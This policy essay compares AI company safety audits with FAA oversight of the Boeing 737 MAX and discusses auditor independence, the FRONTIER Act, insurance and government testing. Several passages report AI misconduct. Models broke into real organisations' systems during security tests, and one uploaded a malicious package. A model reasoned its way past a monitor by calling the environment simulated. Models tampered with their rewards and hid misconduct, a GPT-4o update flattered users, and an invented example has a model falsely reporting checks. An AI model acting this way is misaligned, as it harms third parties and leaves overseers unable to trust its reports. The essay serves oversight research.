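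A model's own reasoning can also falsely reassure its auditors. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests. It later ran newer monitors over the records to see whether they would have caught this. One type, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the worst case because that reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as simulated. This has no parallel in aviation, since MCAS could not generate arguments that might sway the engineer checking it.

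### Telling someone outside

Boeing's unit members mostly had no specific duty to tell the FAA what they knew about MCAS. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained to the Financial Times in 2025 that no law required AI companies to tell the public what their models could do. That was true when the OpenAI testers complained about their deadlines, but California's law has since changed it.

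Confidentiality agreements were another obstacle. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their workers from such agreements so that the workers could warn regulators and the public. Employees also can't report a broken commitment unless they know what the company promised. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee anonymously told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. This is only one account, but it describes a problem that whistleblower laws can't fix.

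In other respects, AI researchers are far more outspoken than Boeing's engineers were. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, was among those who agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. The following month, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From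 Within* (2026) described employees of several AI companies joining public campaigns on policy.

A senior Boeing engineer who wrote anything comparable about the MAX in 2016 would probably have lost his job. But these statements concern the direction of the whole industry. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and, as Stanciuc points out, did not call the companies' safety work fake. A researcher may feel free to predict a catastrophe but not to reveal that a particular model failed a particular test, which a regulator would need to know.

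The commentary *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is too strong for OpenAI, whose models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team noticed, as the commentary mentions, and it could have gone public. The argument is right about Anthropic's cases, which nobody seems to have detected when they happened.

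### Changes after the audit

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, and some of the FAA's engineers kept relying on descriptions of the old version. AI models change more often than aircraft do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, outside testers worked from early March to late June 2024 with snapshots of the model at different stages of training. GPT-4o launched in May, so some of what they tested was older than the released model, and some of the testing came after the launch. OpenAI did hold back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

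The issue came up again in 2025, when a former technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test a version of a model other than the final one. OpenAI answered that the versions it tested were nearly identical to those it released. That may well be true, but confirming it requires testing both. At least one company has since shown that testing the final version is practical, since the September 2026 audit of Mythos 5.1 mostly used that version.

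Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model, the software around it and the ways people use it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly expect checks of a model's behavior to go out of date fastest. They expect checks of a company's decision-making procedures to last longer, because companies change those less often.

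An invented example shows how easily an audit can become outdated. On June 1, Martin's team audits a snapshot of a new model. In 10 of 2,000 simulated sessions (0.5 percent), the model falsely reports having run a check. The company's limit is 1 percent, so the team clears it. Early users then complain that the model gives up too soon on long tasks, and the company trains it for nine more days on tasks that reward finishing. Some of those tasks also reward falsely claiming to have finished. The rate of false reports rises to 3 percent, but nobody knows this yet.

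Martin's manager asks whether the team really has to redo the audit. The change seems small, the benchmark scores have barely moved, and the launch is on June 12. They agree to check 50 sessions. If the true rate is 3 percent, the probability that all 50 look fine is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The probability of finding no more than one false report is about 0.56. If the team finds one, it can reasonably attribute it to chance, because the old version would also have produced at least one in 50 sessions about 22 percent of the time. The company publishes the system card with the original figure of 0.5 percent, which is accurate for the old version, but the company never released that version.

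Nobody in this story lied, and nobody threatened Martin. Boeing was supposed to update its certification plans when it changed MCAS, whereas Martin's company has only its own policy to go by. But repeating all 2,000 sessions would probably have taken a night and found about 60 false reports instead of 10. The company could have avoided this mistake much more easily than Boeing could have retested an aircraft.

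### Too much to check

The FAA office that oversaw the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA had 24 engineers. AI companies don't seem to publish comparable figures for their auditors, but Anthropic's August account indicates the workload. By spring 2026, the company was producing practice environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment that the monitors flagged, and defects were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

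Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. The company deserves credit for stopping to deal with the backlog, whereas the FAA dealt with a shortage of engineers partly by delegating more of the work to Boeing.

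Even so, Anthropic had watched its training more closely than its tests, especially the tests that outside partners ran. For tests in general, it mostly used automated tools to review a sample of the records afterwards. The break-ins happened in tests that a partner had built.

Lack of expertise, the other half of the FAA's problem, is less of a concern for in-house auditors, who may know a model as well as anyone. They could lose that advantage as models improve. One anonymous researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 gives this prediction some support, because it found that the model was better than its predecessors at hiding misconduct.

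### Managers who overrule their experts

In 2019, the FAA's Boeing office rejected an analysis of the 787's fuel tanks and then accepted Boeing's position a week later. The best-documented similar case at an AI company came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much too eager to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because its formal evaluations and user trials looked good. It acknowledged that this had been the wrong decision.

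OpenAI's managers favored a set of good numbers over a few people's impressions, as many sensible managers would have. Boeing had also relied on a typical reaction time of four seconds rather than the ten seconds one pilot took. In both cases, the formal evidence was weakest on the point that had made someone uneasy.

There is less evidence of managers overruling a finding that a model was dangerous. In the account of the 2024 tests, OpenAI's employees lost an argument about the schedule rather than a result. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer think the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some of those with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The executives had not yet made that decision, and the companies were still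 holding those models back.

The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring. The public can read the FAA's two letters about the 787 because a congressional committee obtained and printed them. Nobody has done the same with an AI company's internal records of its release decisions.

### Anthropic investigates its own models

The most detailed evidence about what in-house auditors can and can't do comes from Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Nine days after the disclosure, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it published a much longer alignment assessment, which corrected the first account.

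In each case, a model was working on an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the partner's setup. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

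In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that the internet they could see was part of the simulation, and the company largely took this at face value. In September it withdrew that reading and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

The experiments behind the correction are good. Staff showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. Staff also restarted the model partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic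 concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

The company also acknowledged that its auditors' tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behavior, such as a model searching for users' passwords, but nobody had tested a model on a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

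After the Lion Air crash, Boeing defended its earlier judgment of MCAS to the FAA, but US and Indonesian accident investigators rejected its assumptions about pilots. If Boeing had been the only investigator, its account might have stood. The accident investigators have the legal power to demand evidence, and they don't answer to Boeing or the FAA.

Anthropic replaced its first conclusion with a less comfortable one, which Boeing did not do in a similar period. But Anthropic itself decided what to investigate and how serious it was. It rated each model's behavior on a scale that it calls subjective. It judged that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment and that similar behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. It examined the fourth incident in less depth because it found that one later, and it left a separate case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute for another assessment.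 All of this may be reasonable, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for most of it.

Preparing for an outside investigation improved Anthropic's own search and brought the fourth incident to light. The first search covered about 141,000 records and missed some that should have been included. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which had not yet begun investigating. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found no further cases as serious.

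Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to carry out an independent investigation. METR gets access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. This is much closer to an accident investigation than METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite an investigator.

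Anthropic suspects that defective practice environments contributed to the incidents, an explanation that would especially benefit from an outside check. To test it, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad. The experiment is strong evidence that such environments are dangerous. Anthropic also draws the more flattering conclusion that its cleanup in the spring may have prevented something worse. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company has the environments needed to check it.

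### Where the two fields differ

Martin has no regulator to back him, and he also has no agreed pass mark. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic calls the newer rate concerning but says it is difficult to know how concerning, because it isn't sure how well the test reflects reality. An aviation engineer would not know how to judge a component that failed 30 percent of the time in a test if the test conditions might never occur in flight.

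When results are this open to interpretation, a manager hardly needs to pressure the auditor, who can choose the more convenient reading without feeling that she has given in. That reading may also be correct.

AI models also do part of the auditing, including Anthropic's search for the break-ins. A model has no mortgage or shares, so it doesn't face some of the pressures that Joan does. But one model can mislead another, as happened when the monitor accepted Mythos 5's explanation.

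Other differences favor the AI companies. Many of their safety staff took the job because they were worried about AI, and some, like Hubinger, are willing to embarrass their employer. But most of Boeing's engineers presumably cared about safety too, and they still failed to notice a wrong assumption that everyone shared. A sense of mission can also make it easier for researchers to continue developing AI. Coxon wrote that they can see the dangers clearly and keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. An auditor who believes this could approve a doubtful release for what she sees as safety reasons.

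The companies publish much more about their failures than Boeing did. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it, whereas Boeing apparently never sent the FAA its ten-second simulator result. Skeptics attribute some of this openness to marketing, because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. The skeptics' theory fits general warnings better than it fits an admission that reviewers had let defective training tasks through, since that admission doesn't make a product sound powerful.

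Finally, AI auditors can repeat a test almost as often as they like. They can return a model to the same moment a hundred times and change one detail each time. Boeing could not have done this with a pilot, who would remember the previous attempt. However, this advantage is smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after their output correctly described their surroundings as simulated. More runs would give a more precise rate, but they would not show what the same models would do on the real internet.

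## Who should audit AI companies and what the 737 MAX case has been used to argue

Researchers were drawing lessons for AI from the 737 MAX before most of the official investigations had finished. They and others have since used the case to argue for private regulators, outside auditors and a federal bill. Their conclusions are often more reliable than the facts they cite.

### From regulatory markets to independent auditors

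In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals for AI and license private regulators to pursue them. The regulators would compete for customers, and AI companies would have to buy services from one of them. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

They cite the 737 MAX as one of their warnings. They say the FAA could not keep up with the industry and handed much of its work to Boeing, where managers controlled the people doing it and almost nobody outside the company checked it. They conclude that a government short of staff should delegate to an independent firm rather than to the company it regulates.

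Their best evidence is of weak FAA supervision. In 2012 the Department of Transportation's inspector general substantiated complaints that FAA managers had overridden their own staff's attempts to hold Boeing accountable, including a recommendation to remove an administrator of Boeing's ODA. In fiscal 2014, one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf reviewed the work of nine of them.

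Clark and Hadfield are less careful about the history. They say certification moved from individual engineers to company units in 2004, but Boeing switched in 2009. They also cite 45 certification failures that the FAA missed, but these come from audits covering 2005 to 2008, before Boeing had an ODA, so they count against the older system at least as much as the newer one. Clark and Hadfield do acknowledge that both systems had problems.

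They imagine that aircraft makers had spun out a safety company, overseen by the FAA, to guarantee that new aircraft are safe and that a typical pilot can learn to fly one within a day. That company would have had a reason to test ordinary pilots in a simulator with a broken sensor and all the alarms it triggers, which Boeing had not done. But it would have had only a few possible customers, with Boeing among the largest, and it would have needed someone at Boeing to mention that MCAS had changed.

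Raji, Smart and colleagues, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowed methods from aerospace engineering. In their framework, a company's own auditors examine an AI system at each stage of development and produce a set of documents. One method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and estimate how likely and how bad each failure would be. The researchers presented internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, since outsiders could later use the documents.

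The 737 MAX case is a better argument for giving outsiders access to a company's safety documents than for having the company write more of them. Boeing had hazard assessments and had recorded six times that one pilot took ten seconds to respond. These documents did no good because nobody outside the company saw them until after the crashes.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes from other industries in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They concluded that the right auditor depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. For advanced AI, they recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review governance and security, and run tests that only require using the model. They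 thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Nine regimes are a better basis for advice than the 737 MAX case alone, but using them still requires judging which ones worked.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues took the strongest position, arguing that AI auditors must be "genuinely independent third parties". They base this on Boeing's case, arguing that delegation had grown until the company certified almost everything itself, that its employees felt pressure, and that managers often overruled experts who raised concerns. They also argue that the auditors should be private organizations under public oversight, because governments struggle to match private salaries.

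The MAX case shows that company employees can fail to pass on what a regulator needs to know, but not that private outsiders would have done better, because none were involved. The outside reviewers were FAA engineers, who had the authority to judge MCAS but didn't have an accurate description of it. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem, warning that auditors who lack their own expertise can become "rubber stamps".

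The paper's claim about overruled experts is also too strong for MCAS. A colleague reassured the Boeing engineer who asked about the single sensor, and no manager overruled him. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These authors would gain from the policy they recommend, though this doesn't make them wrong.

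### The 96 percent figure

Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX", and they cite the House Committee's September 2020 report. The number seems to be older than that report. In July 2019 the New York Times reported, citing an FAA official, that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96 percent of its own work. The Times figure covers certification work across the whole company, rather than parts for the 737 MAX, and describes the situation a year after the FAA approved the MAX 8.

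The inspector general's similar figure, 94 percent, is for certification activities at four manufacturers in 2018, so it isn't specific to the MAX either, or even to Boeing.

The best figures on delegation for the MAX are the counts of certification plans. The FAA had delegated all of them by March 2017, so "almost everything" is a fair description of the end of the program. But the counts are weak evidence of who made the important judgments. In November 2016, with 87 percent of the plans delegated, the FAA still retained the stabilizer safety analysis, the document in which its engineers had the best chance of catching the problem. By the same measure, AI companies certify all of their own work, because no one else issues certificates for it.

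A commentary in Fortune (2026) uses Boeing as a good example, arguing that the company could not decide alone to fly an aircraft after finding a structural fault in it, and that AI companies should face the same check. The claim about Boeing is legally correct, but in practice almost everyone who had an accurate description of MCAS when judging its risk worked for Boeing.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, also treats aviation as a model of professional auditing. It contrasts AI with FAA certification, where it says third-party auditors must complete training in a standard called AS9100. But AS9100 is an industry standard for managing quality, and Boeing employees and FAA engineers were the ones who found that the MAX's design complied with the rules. On AI audits, the review reports that more than half of the documents it covers do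 not specify a role for the auditor, and fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard or certification.

### A stronger internal audit function

An internal audit function is a department that checks whether a company follows its own rules and whether its controls work. In a bank, for example, the head of internal audit normally reports to the board, which also approves any decision to appoint or dismiss them. Gomez and colleagues adapt the idea to AI companies, drawing on professional standards for internal auditors.

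Such a department would check whether Martin had enough time, whether anyone retested the model after its last change, and whether the system card matches his findings. It would not repeat his tests. It would need fewer AI researchers than his team does, but enough to notice when a test is weak. The company would pay for it and could give it access to everything.

But the board is part of the company too. Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members was a decent internal check that found pressure and offered a sensible explanation for it. The House Committee got the results from a whistleblower three years later, after two crashes.

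Supporters can reply that a company could set up such a department within months, without waiting for a law, and that its records would help an outside auditor work much faster. These are good reasons to set one up, but mostly as preparation for an outside audit.

### Protected staff inside the company

After the crashes, Congress kept Boeing's employees in their certification role and tried to protect them. In an AI version, a regulator would approve certain in-house auditors, forbid managers to interfere with them, and give each auditor an official to call. The AI company would pay the auditors and could still dismiss them for ordinary reasons, and the regulator could withdraw its approval.

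Auditing by insiders has attracted much less support in AI than outside auditing, but the argument for it is strong, because outsiders often know too little. METR had to rely mostly on what Anthropic supplied about Claude Mythos 5.1, whereas Anthropic's own staff could watch the model during training. In the 737 MAX case, the people who knew about the ten-second result all worked for Boeing.

Insiders miss things too, such as the file-reading incident that an outside partner caught. Insiders and outsiders seem to notice different problems, which is a reason to have both.

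The best objection is that the company keeps its power over the auditors' pay and promotion. The expert panel on Boeing's ODA still worried about this after Congress's reforms, and the problem is worse at an AI company if the auditors own shares in it. A regulator could go further than Congress did by setting these auditors' salaries itself, paying them from a levy on the industry, and barring them from owning shares in their employer. But they would then be employees in little more than name, and their colleagues might stop telling them things informally. Insiders learn much of what they know because their colleagues trust them, so each step toward independence would probably leave the auditors knowing less.

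### Outside auditors and the FRONTIER Act

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, which relies less on what the company says, is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.

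US companies mostly choose whether to hire such auditors. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage suggested that large customers or insurers could insist on audits. His institute, AVERI, takes money from the AI Underwriting Company, from current and former employees of AI companies (though not executives), and from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations. Those organizations would be private bodies licensed by government to check AI companies against public safety goals.

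The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require yearly outside audits of companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The audits would check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization. It would judge both whether the company followed the framework and whether the framework was good enough. The organization could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it would send its report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time. Simultaneous reporting would be an improvement on Boeing's ODA, whose members had to try to solve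 a problem internally before the FAA heard about it.

But the organization could not stop a release, and the bill doesn't require anyone's approval beforehand. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The bill sets the same high threshold for "catastrophic" as California's law, so if a model falsely claimed to have run checks, Martin's employer could still release it on schedule.

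The bill's standard is also vague. A company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each verification organization would propose its own tests and measures for judging this, and the government would have to approve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system that separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter, but under this bill the tester would write much of the detailed standard. Another Fathom article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* in the Washington Examiner, compared verification under an earlier draft to a crash test of the product, but the bill as introduced focuses more on how the company manages risk.

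Timing is another weakness. Anthropic released two versions of its best model ten weeks apart in the fall of 2026, and at that pace a company could release two models between scheduled reports. The organization must issue an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds, but it first has to learn that something has changed, and the FAA's engineers never learned that MCAS had.

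Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight starts too late if no records are made at the time. The bill requires both sides to keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years, but it doesn't specifically require a company to record how it decided on a release. Germer's point fits the MAX case, where investigators could reconstruct Boeing's decisions only because its engineers had written so much down.

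The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), had a section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill does not. An employee could presumably use the July bill's confidential channel for members of the public, but the bill would not protect her job. This seems like a bad omission, because verification organizations will depend on employees to tell them where to look.

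Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees and had taken no further action by early September. Later that month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

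### Who hires the referee

The most serious flaw in these plans may be that the companies would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A strict organization would risk losing customers to a lenient one. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, makes this criticism of the plans. It also applies it to a Connecticut pilot, under which the state may approve up to five verification organizations, and to a California bill that failed this year.

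The FRONTIER Act does not prohibit a company from replacing a verification organization it finds too strict. The act bans linking pay to results for the yearly audit, but does not explicitly extend that ban to verification. It leaves conflicts of interest in verification to later regulations, which could fix the problem. The bill also requires yearly reports to Congress on whether the organizations are independent.

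Credit rating agencies are a closer precedent here than Boeing. As Clark and Hadfield explain, investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose debt they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that they soon had to downgrade to junk. Clark and Hadfield put much of the blame on weak government oversight and point out that regulators had also shielded the agencies from lawsuits.

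The FRONTIER Act would give verification organizations similar protection from liability. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, they would be liable only for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, firms might be reluctant to accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

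In return, an organization would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The rating agencies never faced a penalty that severe. But two agencies dominated their market, and regulators found it very hard to do without them. If only two or three organizations can audit the leading AI companies, the government will hesitate to revoke a license.

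There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

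The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered, and smoke is easier to measure than a model's honesty. It still suggests a simple amendment, under which the Department of Commerce could assign verification organizations to companies and pay the organizations from a levy.

The AI Frontiers essay argues that compulsory liability insurance is the better option. An insurer has a reason to be strict because it loses its own money if it misjudges a company. In a blog post, the Institute for Law and AI adds that insurers can have better incentives than the people they insure. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also lowers her neighbors' risk but gains nothing from that, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the lower risk to every house.

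CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the main reason for doubt, which is that insurers can't price the risk because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed precautions exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. CSIS is writing about businesses that use AI, but an insurer of Anthropic or OpenAI would face a harder version of the same problem and would need auditors before it could set a premium. An insurer also can't lose more than it has, so its incentives are weakest for the largest disasters.

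### Testing by government

A government tester avoids some of these conflicts because the company doesn't choose it, can't dismiss it, and doesn't pay its staff, except perhaps through fees. In the US, however, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a company's models only if the company consents. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a June order that kept this voluntary approach.

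According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that Congress strengthen CAISI, write existing and pending state AI laws into federal law, and then stop states from passing their own. A single competent tester would be good for safety, but it would also be easier for OpenAI to deal with than fifty states.

The usual objection to government audits is that governments can't hire qualified auditors, because no civil service can match the shares that Anthropic's employees hold. Critics can add that the FAA's engineers missed the problem with MCAS.

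The MAX is weaker evidence for this objection than it seems, because the FAA's engineers mainly lacked information rather than ability. A law could give government testers the access that Boeing's paperwork did not give the FAA. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a useful team, and it reported a Claude incident of its own in 2026. The accident investigators who rejected Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also public employees.

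Political pressure is a more serious problem. A company can't dismiss a government tester, but a president can replace the tester's director and Congress can cut its budget. In the FAA's survey, many employees cited fear of retribution. A government that wants its companies to win an AI race might put similar pressure on its testers.

### What an ODA for AI would need

An ODA-like scheme would give Martin some of the government's authority. Most of what makes this possible in aviation doesn't yet exist for AI in the US.

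| In aviation | Nearest equivalent in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A type certificate, which the maker must have | None; the company decides when to release | A law requiring approval before release |
| Written airworthiness rules | Thresholds that each company sets | Agreed tests with pass marks |
| A procedures manual that the FAA approves | Published safety frameworks | A regulator's approval of the framework and of major changes |
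| Certification plans, with some items retained by the FAA | Tests described in system cards | A plan the regulator sees early, and its right to keep items |
| Unit members whom the FAA approves | In-house auditors whom the company chooses | Qualifications and outside approval |
| FAA advisors whom unit members can call | Internal reporting channels and state officials | A technical expert in government for each auditor |
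| A ban on interference, with fines for supervisors | Some protection for whistleblowers | A ban on pressuring an auditor over a finding |
| A duty to disclose dangerous failures and design changes | Risk summaries and incident reports | A duty to report bad test results and to test again after changes |
| An FAA office that inspects the unit | CAISI, through voluntary agreements | Enough staff, with a legal right to inspect |

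A company could write the manual and test plans on its own, and Congress could ban interference without creating the rest. The certificate and the pass marks would be much harder to establish.

Martin's case from June shows why the pass marks matter. Under an ODA-like scheme, the nine days of training after his audit would count as a design change. His earlier finding would no longer be valid, and he would have to repeat the full audit instead of checking 50 sessions. The model would fail the 1 percent limit, and his manager could not lawfully release it on June 12.

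This works only because the example assumes a regulator has already agreed that 1 percent is the right limit and that nine days of training is a big enough change to require a new audit. Both decisions are difficult. Aviation engineers built up such rules over decades, partly from crashes. AI companies change their models too often for anyone to copy aviation's procedures directly. For example, the FAA has 30 days to decide on a new unit member, almost half of the ten weeks between Anthropic's two fall releases.

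A further problem is that the ODA rules don't let the FAA delegate the certification of unproven technologies. A regulator that applied this rule to advanced AI would have to keep most of the important work, because there is no established way to show that a model is honest. It would need capable testers of its own before it could safely delegate much to people like Martin.
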